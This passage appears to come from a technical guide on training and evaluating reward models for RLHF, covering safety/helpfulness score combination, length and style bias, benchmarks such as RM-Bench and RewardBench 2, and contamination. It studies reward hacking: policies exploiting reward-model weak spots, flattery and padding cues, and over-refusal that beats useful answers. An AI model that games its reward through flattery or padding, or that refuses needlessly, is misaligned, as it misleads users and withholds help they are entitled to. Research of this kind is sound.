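Touvron and colleagues suggest that the conflict between helpfulness and safety may make a single reward model harder to train, because it would have to learn both which response is better and which prompts are adversarial. In their tests, the safety model was poor at judging helpfulness, while the helpfulness model was almost as good as the safety model at judging safety. A shortage of helpfulness examples may partly explain the safety model's weakness. Meta included a substantial proportion of safety pairs in the helpfulness model's training data, but only about 10% of the safety model's data were helpfulness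 pairs. Even that 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

To train the policy with PPO, Meta had to turn two scores into one. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the rule for a response is

score = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

score = helpfulness score, otherwise

Suppose a response to an untagged prompt scores 0.90 for helpfulness. Under Meta's rule, its final score is 0.10 if its safety score is 0.10, but 0.90 if its safety score is 0.20. A plain average would give 0.50 and 0.55, so a response's helpfulness could make up for its danger. Meta's rule prevents this, provided the safety model detects the danger.

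The safety model often misses unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The tags on risky prompts provide a second safeguard, but the reward for a tagged prompt ignores helpfulness, so a flat refusal with a safety score of 0.95 beats a careful and useful answer with a score of 0.90.

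Meta then converted each score s to log(s / (1 − s)), which turns 0.10 into −2.2 and 0.90 into 2.2, and rescaled the results to balance them against the KL penalty.

### Datasets with both labels on the same response

In HH-RLHF and Meta's data, each pair of responses has either a helpfulness label or a safety label, so nobody can tell how often the more helpful response was also the more harmful one. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has both kinds of label. It contains 333,963 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels and 361,903 pairs of comparison data covering helpfulness and harmlessness.

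*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, reports that the annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, discrimination and breaches of privacy. They labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked two answers to the same question twice, once for harmfulness and once for helpfulness.

Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wireless network. One answer gives working instructions, and the other declines and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. Annotators may judge the first more helpful and the second less harmful. If the dataset records both judgements, a developer can train two reward models on the same responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and choose later how to combine them.

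The two labels also reveal answers that are safe but of little use. In BeaverTails, annotators judged 55% of the outputs harmless. The audit's classifier labelled 19% of the harmless conversations unhelpful.

*Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset takes its prompts from BeaverTails and emphasises comparisons between safe and unsafe responses. It also reports that many of BeaverTails' prompts come from the conversations in which Anthropic's workers tried to provoke harmful responses, and that BeaverTails' responses come from Alpaca-7B. Alpaca-7B is one of the weakest models in UltraFeedback's pool, so a reward model that detects its harmful answers may not detect those of a much stronger model.

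### Leaving unsafe prompts out

NVIDIA removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses from HelpSteer3-Preference, including those with profanity, illegal content, stereotypes or personal information. This spares annotators unpleasant work and makes the dataset easier to publish, but a reward model trained on it gets almost no examples of when to refuse.

The effect seems to depend on the base model. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already gone through Meta's safety training. On the safety questions in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the model trained on the English data scored 90.4% and the one trained on the multilingual data scored 94.1%. The same base model scored 94.2% after training on Skywork-Preference, which includes safety data.

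Smaller models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference did worse on a different test, the safety questions in RewardBench 2. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on the dataset. The one with four billion parameters scored 73.3% and the one with eight billion scored 78.9%, while three other open reward models scored between 91.8% and 94.2%. Those three differed from the Qwen3 models in both base model and training data, so the lack of unsafe prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference is a likely but unproven cause of the gap. A developer who uses a dataset without unsafe prompts should at least test safety separately, and may need to add pairs from a dataset such as BeaverTails.

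### How RM-Bench separates correctness from style

If the correct answer in a test pair is also the longer one, a reward model's preference for it could be due to either correctness or length. RM-Bench therefore varies correctness and style independently.

GPT-4o wrote a correct response to each of the benchmark's chat questions, and the benchmark's builders created a wrong one by inserting an error, sometimes by changing a single word. People then checked both. A language model rewrote each response in two plainer styles, so every prompt has a correct and a wrong answer in three versions: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports that the benchmark has about 1,330 prompts, covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. The safety prompts include some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer.

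Each correct version meets each wrong version, which makes nine comparisons per prompt, or about 12,000 in all. The benchmark groups them by whether style favours the correct answer:

| | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is long | Wrong answer is long and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer is short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer is long** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer is long and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

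A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate in all three groups. One that always chose the more elaborate style and otherwise guessed would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as pure guessing, so the gap between Easy and Hard is more informative than the overall score.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score, was right on 89.0% of Easy comparisons but only 46.6% of Hard ones, where style favors the worse response. Random guessing would score 50%.

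Wang and colleagues used this design to compare their English and multilingual reward models. They trained the English model on the general, science and code parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, and the multilingual model on the part in 13 other languages.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Short | Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
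| Short | Long and formatted | 54.9% | 76.7% |
| Long | Long | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Long | Long and formatted | 75.8% | 79.8% |

The two models were equally good at spotting the error when the styles matched. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's score fell by 24.8 percentage points and the multilingual model's by only 6.4. Formatting mattered less than length, and adding it to a wrong answer that was already long lowered the English model's score by five to eight points.

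### Where the preference for length comes from

A slight preference for longer responses in the data is enough to teach a reward model to favour length. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier work which found that annotators chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, so always choosing the longer response would beat random guessing on all of them. The same work found that this imbalance led to a strong correlation between length and score in reward models.

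The parts of HelpSteer3-Preference show a similar pattern. For each part, the table lists the average difference in length between preferred and rejected responses and the RM-Bench accuracy of a reward model trained on that part alone.

| Part of the dataset | Preferred responses longer by | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
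| Science and mathematics | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% |

The model trained on the part with the smallest difference in length was least affected by style, and the model trained on the part with the largest difference was most affected. Four parts are too few to prove the connection, especially since they also differ in subject and annotators. For instance, NVIDIA asked annotators of code to consider whether it had enough comments, and comments make a response longer.

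Formatting doesn't fit the pattern as well. Preferred responses in the multilingual part had 263% more headings and 77% more bold text than rejected ones, a larger difference than in any English part, yet formatting influenced the multilingual model less. However, headings were rare, averaging one for every three preferred responses.

The guidelines told annotators that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on their choice, and that they should slightly prefer the shorter of two equally good responses. Even so, 31% of their written reasons contained a word about length or detail. Some of the preference for longer responses is probably legitimate, because a longer answer may include something the user needs. A reward model cannot easily learn the difference between length and completeness from the labels, because the two so often go together.

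Training a policy makes the difference much larger. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with each of their reward models and measured its answers to the 500 prompts in Arena Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares responses.

| Reward model used in training | Average characters | Average headings | Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3,020 | 0.6 | 62.4 |
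| English | 10,203 | 9.0 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 2,945 | 1.3 | 69.8 |

In the English data, preferred responses were at most 19% longer than rejected ones, but after training with the English reward model, the policy's responses were more than three times as long as before. In one example, a user asks for a folk tune in a text-based musical notation. The starting model writes a tune and briefly explains it. The trained policy adds an introduction to the notation, a list of software for playing the tune and five tips for composing another.

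Wang and colleagues argue that such additions can help beginners, and that readers can skip what they don't need. The Arena Hard scores seem to support this, but an AI judge may favor long answers, as the reward model does, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the 24.6-point gain reflects better answers. The scores do show that the reward model less affected by style won't necessarily produce the higher-scoring policy.

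### Flattery, vagueness and other cues

Length is the easiest cue to measure, but reward models can learn subtler ones. Researchers look for them with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of responses that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. If the reward model consistently scores one version higher, it is responding to that feature.

Rewriting a response to make such a pair can change more than the intended feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a language model rewrite each response twice. In the test for vagueness, the first rewrite touches on many related topics without giving details. The second covers only the most relevant topic, in depth and at roughly the same length, so length can't explain why a reward model prefers the vague version. In the test for jargon, the second rewrite replaces technical terms with everyday words.

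This method requires the researcher to know which cue to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose cues. The model reads two responses that a reward model has scored and describes what the higher-scoring one does differently. The researchers then add that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation counts as confirmed only if adding the behaviour raises the one response's score and removing it lowers the other's. The best version's explanations passed this test 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's.

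From 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, they identified six suspicious cues: padding, a polished and formal style, repeating the user's own details, adding related topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. The differences can be as small as one word, as in their example of assertive wording, where "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy". They also found that the reward model favoured a friendly, validating tone, which could lead a policy to flatter its users.

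### Removing the cues

Counterfactual pairs can also serve as training data. He and colleagues inserted one of the cues into only the rejected response of ordinary preference pairs. After checking that the chosen response was still better, they trained the reward model further on these pairs, so that it would learn to prefer the better response even when the worse one had the cue. As a control, they trained it on the same number of ordinary pairs.

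The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench and on its flattery subset. The benchmark tests reward models on responses designed to get high scores without being good.

| Reward model and test | Before | More ordinary pairs | Pairs with inserted cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, all | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, flattery | 68.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, all | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
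| RM-Mistral-7B, flattery | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, all | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, flattery | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

More than half of each overall gain came from having more data. The inserted cues added between 0.4 and 3.1 points. Ordinary pairs made all three reward models worse at resisting flattery. With the targeted pairs, FsfairX and RM-Mistral ended above their starting scores, but the Skywork model still lost 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 after the ordinary pairs. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general correctness, rose or fell by less than two points.

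DynaCF, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses counterfactuals to decide how much weight each existing pair should have. Before training, simple rules remove surface features from the chosen response, such as headings, repetition and confident phrases. During training, the reward model scores both versions against the rejected response. If the score gap changes a lot, the model was relying on the removed features, and the pair gets less weight:

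sensitivity = average change in the score gap + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference

weight = the larger of 0.1 and (1 − sensitivity)

Here μ sets the penalty for a reversal. If the chosen response leads by 2.0 with its headings and by 1.6 without them, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair has a weight of 0.6. If removing the headings eliminates the lead, the weight falls to 0.1.

On RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, DynaCF raised the accuracy of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 41.3% to 50.0%, and that of the eight-billion-parameter model from 49.8% to 54.4%. Each comparison is a choice between two answers, so the smaller model only improved from below chance to chance level. Accuracy on Easy comparisons barely changed. The method added about 12% to training overhead.

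The weights have to be updated as the reward model trains. When Liu et al. fixed them before training, Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, below the result with no correction. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts, so its scores don't indicate which pairs will teach them. Adding the edited pairs as extra training examples also lowered the overall score, from 73.1% to as low as 71.8%. He et al. had more success with edited pairs, but they added the cue to the rejected response, whereas DynaCF's edits remove it from the chosen one.

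Wang, Donoway and Murfet used RM-Bench itself to calculate a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs. They sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and checked whether the copies that did better on a given pair also did better on Hard comparisons. They then retrained the model, giving more weight to pairs that should help on Hard comparisons and less to pairs that mainly help on Easy ones. About 5% of pairs received a negative weight, so they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

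On RM-Bench, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the overall score stayed about the same. The reward model became less dependent on style without getting better at finding errors. Because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test, the Hard result probably overstates the improvement. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

The correction also made safety judgements less accurate. On prompts that a model should answer, accuracy on Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The team traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs teach a reward model not to favour needless refusals, but the correction treated them as more examples of length bias. When the team restored their normal weight, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to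 13.3, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.

Setting separate targets for each subject almost eliminated the drop on these prompts. But hard accuracy then rose by 10.2 points instead of 14.2, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points. Removing one bias can create another, so developers have to retest safety after any correction for length.

The calculation took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The same weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma 2 model and by 13.6 points for a larger one. The gain for Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8 points, so the weights reflect the model family as well as the data.

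### Whether attribute labels help

The first HelpSteer had a separate verbosity rating, partly to stop reward models from confusing length with quality. Careful helpfulness ratings don't prevent this on their own. The NVIDIA model that scored 94.1% on RewardBench learned from such ratings and then from preferences. Wang and colleagues report that it was right on 92.2% of RM-Bench's Easy comparisons but only 48.0% of its Hard ones.

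Giving the reward model information about length doesn't necessarily help either. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four measurements to the text of HH-RLHF's responses: length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt. The models' scores for telling chosen from rejected responses rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the test labels came from the same dataset, so if its annotators favoured certain surface features, a model that relied more on those features would also score higher.

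Developers can use attribute labels to correct for length. ArmoRM subtracts a share of the verbosity rating from every other rating, and NVIDIA gave verbosity a negative weight when it ranked responses. Neither correction targets flattery or an assertive tone, which HelpSteer's annotators did not rate.

A verbosity rating also has an advantage over a character count, because annotators judge verbosity against what the prompt asked for. A full answer to a harmless medical question is much longer than a refusal but need not be verbose, so a correction based on the rating could penalise padding without penalising the answer for its length. To test this, a developer could train the same base model on HelpSteer2 with and without the correction, then compare the two reward models on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and on its prompts that should be answered.

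## Testing the reward model, and how the tests themselves age

RM-Bench measures one weakness, a reward model's reliance on length and formatting. To measure a reward model's overall quality, developers also test it on preference data in the same form as the training data. Its accuracy is the share of prompts on which it gives the better response the highest score.

### How to read a score

Whether 68% is a good accuracy for a reward model depends on the test set. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the highest achievable accuracy on some older test sets, including the one in HH-RLHF, at 60% to 70%, because annotators often disagreed. On those tests, 68% may be as good as a reward model can get. If every label has a checkable reason, such as a bug in the rejected program, a perfect reward model would score 100%, so 68% is weak.

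The accuracy expected from guessing also varies, from 50% with two responses to 25% with four. With four responses, a reward model that scores the right answer above any given wrong one 80% of the time has to win all three comparisons. Its accuracy could be as low as 40%, if every error falls on a different prompt, or as high as 80%, if the errors fall on the same prompts.

Two papers can report very different numbers from the same test. RewardBench 2 has four responses to most prompts, but *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each set of four into three pairs, which raises the score expected from random guessing to 50%. It also uses only the mathematics and safety questions, which make up 633 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. Its results therefore cannot be compared with the benchmark's standard scores.

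Small test sets add random error. RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts on following precise instructions, so a score of 42% on them has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

### Where the questions and answers come from

| Test | Prompts | Right and wrong answers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | 2,985, mostly from existing tests | Better and worse models' answers, correct and faulty solutions, refusals and harmful answers | 50% |
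| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes (2024) | 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena | Answers from 20 models, labelled by visitors' votes | 50% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness (2024) | 2,555 from five existing tests | 32 answers per prompt from one model, checked by program | 50% on pairs |
| JudgeBench (2024) | Difficult questions from existing tests | Correct and incorrect answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 50% |
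| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 1,865, mostly unreleased user prompts | Usually one right answer and three wrong ones | 25% |

RewardBench was the first general benchmark for reward models. In one of its easier subsets, the chosen answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca-7B. The code questions pair a working program with a buggy version. The safety questions include dangerous requests that should be refused and 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words but should be answered.

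In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that deliberately inserted errors differ from the mistakes a policy makes during training. For the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), they had a model answer each question 32 times and used a program to mark the answers. They generally dropped questions that the model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so the reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger model. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

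JudgeBench also tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its coding problems come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks.

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used a different method for each of six subjects:

- **Factuality:** Models answered some prompts normally and others with an instruction to include subtle errors. Two AI judges labelled the answers, and the team kept only labels on which they agreed.
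- **Precise instructions:** The team added a constraint to each prompt, such as avoiding the letter "u", and a program checked the answers.
- **Mathematics:** The team found likely correct answers by majority vote among the models' answers, then checked every question by hand.
- **Safety:** GPT-4o compared answers with written rules on when a model should comply, and people verified the examples.
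- **Focus:** A language model slightly rewrote the prompt, so that answers to the new version were off-topic for the original.
- **Ties:** Each question has several equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven.

On the Ties questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. Otherwise, training may teach the policy always to give one right answer, such as "red", more strongly than it teaches the policy to be correct.

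This rule makes the overall chance level lower than 25%. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists a reward model based on Qwen3-0.6B that averaged 25.7% on the five subjects with four answers, almost exactly the chance level. Its 5.5% on Ties lowered its overall score to 22.4%.

### How RewardBench wore out

Part of RewardBench was nearly saturated from the start. Of the 20 best open models that Lambert and colleagues listed in 2024, 18 scored above 90% on the ordinary chat questions. Only the harder chat questions, where the best score was 76.8%, left much room for improvement.

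By 2025, the best overall scores on RewardBench exceeded 95%, and Wang and colleagues concluded in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that it was no longer useful for comparing the strongest reward models. They also pointed out artefacts, accidental features that give away the right answer. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen answer appeared in a box and the rejected one came after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could get these pairs right by learning to prefer boxes, without checking any mathematics.

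Mathematics accounts for half of RewardBench's reasoning score, and so for an eighth of the average over its four main sections. A reward model that recognised the box every time and guessed on everything else would score about six points higher overall than one that only guessed, which is more than the gap between 95% and a perfect score.

Another artefact favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements, because GPT-4 had also determined the labels for some of the harder chat questions.

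High scores on RewardBench also stopped predicting high scores on other tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 open reward models on RewardBench and newer tests. Models that scored higher on RewardBench generally scored higher on the other tests too, but improvements from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably carry over. One Gemma-based reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 95.0% on RewardBench but averaged 67.0% on six other tests, while a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 85.2% on RewardBench and averaged 68.6% on the same six.

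The leaderboard had become less varied too. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so developers could learn little from a high ranking about which preference data to use.

### Scores on the newer tests

RM-Bench was meant to leave more room for improvement, and the best overall score in its first results was 70.1%. NVIDIA reached 82.4% with HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, and later that year *Skywork-Reward-V2* reported 96.0% for a reward model with eight billion parameters. A model that gets every Easy and Normal comparison right still needs about 88% on the Hard ones to score 96% overall. The best overall model in the original results scored 46.6% on the Hard comparisons. Reward models can now largely avoid being misled by style on RM-Bench, so the test has little room left to separate the best of them.

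JudgeBench has aged more slowly. The best reward model in its early results scored 64.3%. Wang and colleagues raised this to 73.7% with an ordinary reward model, and to 78.6% with one that writes a critique before scoring and averages 32 attempts. The second method needs more than 100 times as much compute per attempt, so it is impractical for most policy training.

On RewardBench 2, leading reward models initially scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. The highest score that Malik and colleagues list is 84.1%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 86.8% for the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a written guide to judging. That average leaves out Ties, one of the benchmark's six subjects, so the fair comparison is with the Skywork model's average of 84.7% on the other five.

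| Subject | Skywork-Reward-V2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6% | 69.1% | 84.4% |
| Precise instructions | 66.3% | 45.0% | 76.1% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% | 70.7% | 84.7% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 68.0% | 96.4% |
| Focus | 98.4% | 88.6% | 92.3% |
| **Average of the five** | **84.7%** | **68.3%** | **86.8%** |

Scores for safety and focus are now close to the maximum. Reward models differ mainly in their scores for precise instruction following and mathematics, so the subject scores are more informative than the average.

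The guide's large effect should also be treated with caution. Yue and colleagues developed the guide from 100 cases in each subject of the same benchmark and tested it on the rest. Some of the gain may come from fitting the guide to how this benchmark's builders judge right and wrong, particularly on safety. Only 60 instruction-following prompts remained for the test, so that score has a margin of error of about 11 points.

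Some newer tests measure a different quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which the chosen response meets a particular user's stated needs and the rejected one ignores them. The best score in any of its three subject areas was 75.9%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led on RewardBench 2, scored between 67% and 72%.

Most of these scores come from reward models that had no information about the user. They could still score above 50% because the chosen responses were also somewhat better overall. People rated the chosen responses about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. The benchmark therefore measures general quality as well as personal fit.

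### Contamination and unreleased prompts

A test becomes contaminated when its prompts or answers get into the training data. A reward model may then score well because it has seen the questions before. RewardBench was especially vulnerable to contamination because it reused prompts from well-known public tests that developers also use for training.

According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the company Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its preference dataset because they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts, leaving about 80,000. On RewardBench 2, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 75.8% before the removal and 75.3% after, so the removed pairs had evidently added little skill that carried over to new questions.

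Developers can also overfit to a test without training on it, by repeatedly choosing the data and settings that score best. Malik and colleagues found signs of this when they compared reward models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores agreed more closely for models the team had trained itself, without tuning them to either benchmark, than for models from other developers.

About 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts are previously unreleased requests from WildChat users. RewardBench 2 also checks its prompts for overlap with 20 common language model tests. Without this check, a reward model's score could appear to predict a policy's performance only because the reward model and the policy were tested on the same questions.

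Once a benchmark built on unreleased prompts is published, developers can train on those prompts, deliberately or by accident. PPE has a more lasting remedy for its human-vote data, because its builders can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena at any time, with current models and requests. Collecting new votes also prevents a less obvious kind of ageing, in which the answers stay secret but come from models much weaker than the ones a reward model now has to score.

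### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results well, with a correlation of 0.87 for average performance across 113 reward models. Factuality scores had the strongest link with overall performance, and mathematics scores predicted results in both mathematics and coding. The link was weaker for IFEval, a test of following instructions, and PopQA, a test of factual recall.

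Training a policy is a harder test of a reward model. Frick and colleagues selected nine popular, high-scoring reward models and used each to choose preference pairs for the same 8,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set with DPO, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

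Among these top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. InternLM2-20B-Reward, for example, scored 90.2% on RewardBench, slightly above the OffsetBias reward model's 89.0%. But the policy trained with InternLM2 had an Arena score of 1173, below the untrained model's 1178, while the OffsetBias policy reached 1200. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached 1216, which means it would beat the untrained model about 55% of the time.

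The negative correlation comes from nine reward models that had all been chosen for their strong results. At the top of the range, artefacts and overfitting can matter more than real differences in quality, so the correlation doesn't mean that a bad reward model is better than a good one.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the policies' Arena scores better, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank 20 language models from best to worst was almost unrelated to those scores. A reward model can rank the models correctly overall while misjudging many individual answers, and DPO learns from individual pairs.

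A reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the policy's score better than its average performance did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. However, they compared many measures using only nine policies, so the best correlations are probably somewhat inflated. Several of them had also helped build Athene, the reward model that ranked first.

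NVIDIA's work with HelpSteer3-Preference shows that two tests can give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues trained their policy with the English and multilingual reward models, and also with an older reward model that had scored 94.1% on RewardBench. WildBench and Arena Hard both test the policy on requests from real users.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy on Arena Hard | Policy on WildBench |
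|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 | 58.9 |

JudgeBench, unlike RM-Bench, gave its highest score to the reward model that trained the best policy. But both tests ranked the older reward model last, although its policy came second. Part of this disagreement could come from the policy test, Arena Hard, because its AI judge may favor the longer answers that the English reward model encourages.

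Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar reversal in creative writing. They trained AI judges of several sizes to choose the better of two stories. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. The researchers then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. In seven of eight comparisons, the less accurate judge produced the better policy.

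More training could also make a judge less useful for training a policy. A four-billion-parameter reasoning judge improved from 60.0% to 83.2% accuracy on the fixed test. The policy trained with the improved judge did much better at first, peaking at a rating of 803, but fell to 501 by the end, below the 542 reached by the policy trained with the original judge. Some partly trained judges also produced better policies than the final, more accurate version.

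These ratings came from a larger AI judge, not from people. It agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of human-written stories, but nobody measured its agreement with readers on the policies' stories. It also gave its verdicts immediately and had the same kind of training as the judges that did better, so it may share their preferences. A smaller follow-up with a different AI judge was inconclusive.

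### The reward model's origin

In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, the policy improved much less when the reward model had a different origin from the policy, even if that reward model had a high benchmark score. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The mismatched reward models were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Both models descend from the same Llama base model, but that was not enough because they differed in the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Reducing the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove the gap. Mismatched prompts also hurt, as when a reward model trained only on Skywork's data was used to train a policy on Tulu's prompts.

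Scores on other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly. The finding comes from one starting policy and 17 reward models, all of which used the same tokenizer as the policy. It may not hold to the same degree for larger models or other training methods.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe, including its data and settings, to their own model. If they download the highest-scoring reward model instead, it may be built on the wrong base model. On mathematics, reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat ones ten times as large from the Llama and Tulu families, whichever of the two preference datasets the team used. A high leaderboard score may therefore reflect the base model more than the preference data.

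### Score gaps and harmless errors

The size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores, also affects training. If a policy is equally likely to produce two responses, the push towards the higher-scoring one is proportional to the difference between their scores, so a gap of 0.01 gives a hundredth of the push of a gap of 1. Shang and colleagues summarise earlier work by members of the same team, which found that training slows when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all of the policy's responses. The relevant measure is the variance of the scores on the policy's own responses, so the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly.

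Some wrong rankings, on the other hand, do little damage. In policy training, responses that score below the policy's current average generally become less likely. Shang and colleagues therefore count a test item as correct if

highest score of a wrong response < the larger of (score of the right response, policy's average score)

Suppose the reward model gives the policy's responses to a prompt an average score of 0.4, but gives the right response 0.1 and the wrong one 0.2. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the adjusted measure, because training would make both responses less likely. The error is still harmful if the right response was the best one available, since the policy learns to avoid it.

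The adjusted measure usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. Correlations were still below 0.4, so neither measure can replace a trial training run.

### How to choose a test

The best test depends on how the developer will use the reward model. For best-of-N, a public benchmark such as RewardBench 2 can narrow the choice considerably. For policy training, it can rule out poor reward models, but the developer needs data from their own policy to make the final choice.

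1. Choose public tests that resemble the intended use and still separate the leading reward models. Use the standard scoring, and check the number of prompts and the chance level before comparing results.
2. Search the reward model's training data for the test's prompts and remove any matches.
3. Look at the score for each subject, since a good average can hide a weakness that the policy will exploit. Include RM-Bench's Hard comparisons to check for reliance on style.
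4. Build a private test from the requests that the policy will receive. Set aside whole prompts before training the reward model, so that no response appears in both the training data and the test.
5. Have the current policy write several responses to each prompt, and ask several people to judge each pair. At an accuracy of about 70%, 200 pairs give a margin of error of six points and 1,000 pairs give three.
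6. Measure accuracy on these pairs, along with how much the scores vary between responses to the same prompt.
7. Train the policy briefly with the two or three best candidates and have people compare the results. Judge some pairs from the trained policies as well, because a reward model that was accurate at the start may fail on what the policy has learned to write.

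## Why preference data loses value as models improve

A preference dataset can become less useful for several reasons. Each has its own warning sign, and a developer who can tell the reasons apart knows which part of the data to replace.

### Responses drift away from the training data

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it learned from. If its error is the share of pairs it ranks wrongly, the cost of drift is

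gap = error on pairs written by the current policy − error on unused pairs from the original dataset

A reward model that misranks 25% of the pairs held out from training and 35% of pairs written by the current policy has a gap of 10 percentage points. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates the error on held-out pairs from the gap because reducing each requires different data. More pairs like those in the training set can reduce the 25%, but closing the gap requires pairs closer to what the policy now writes.

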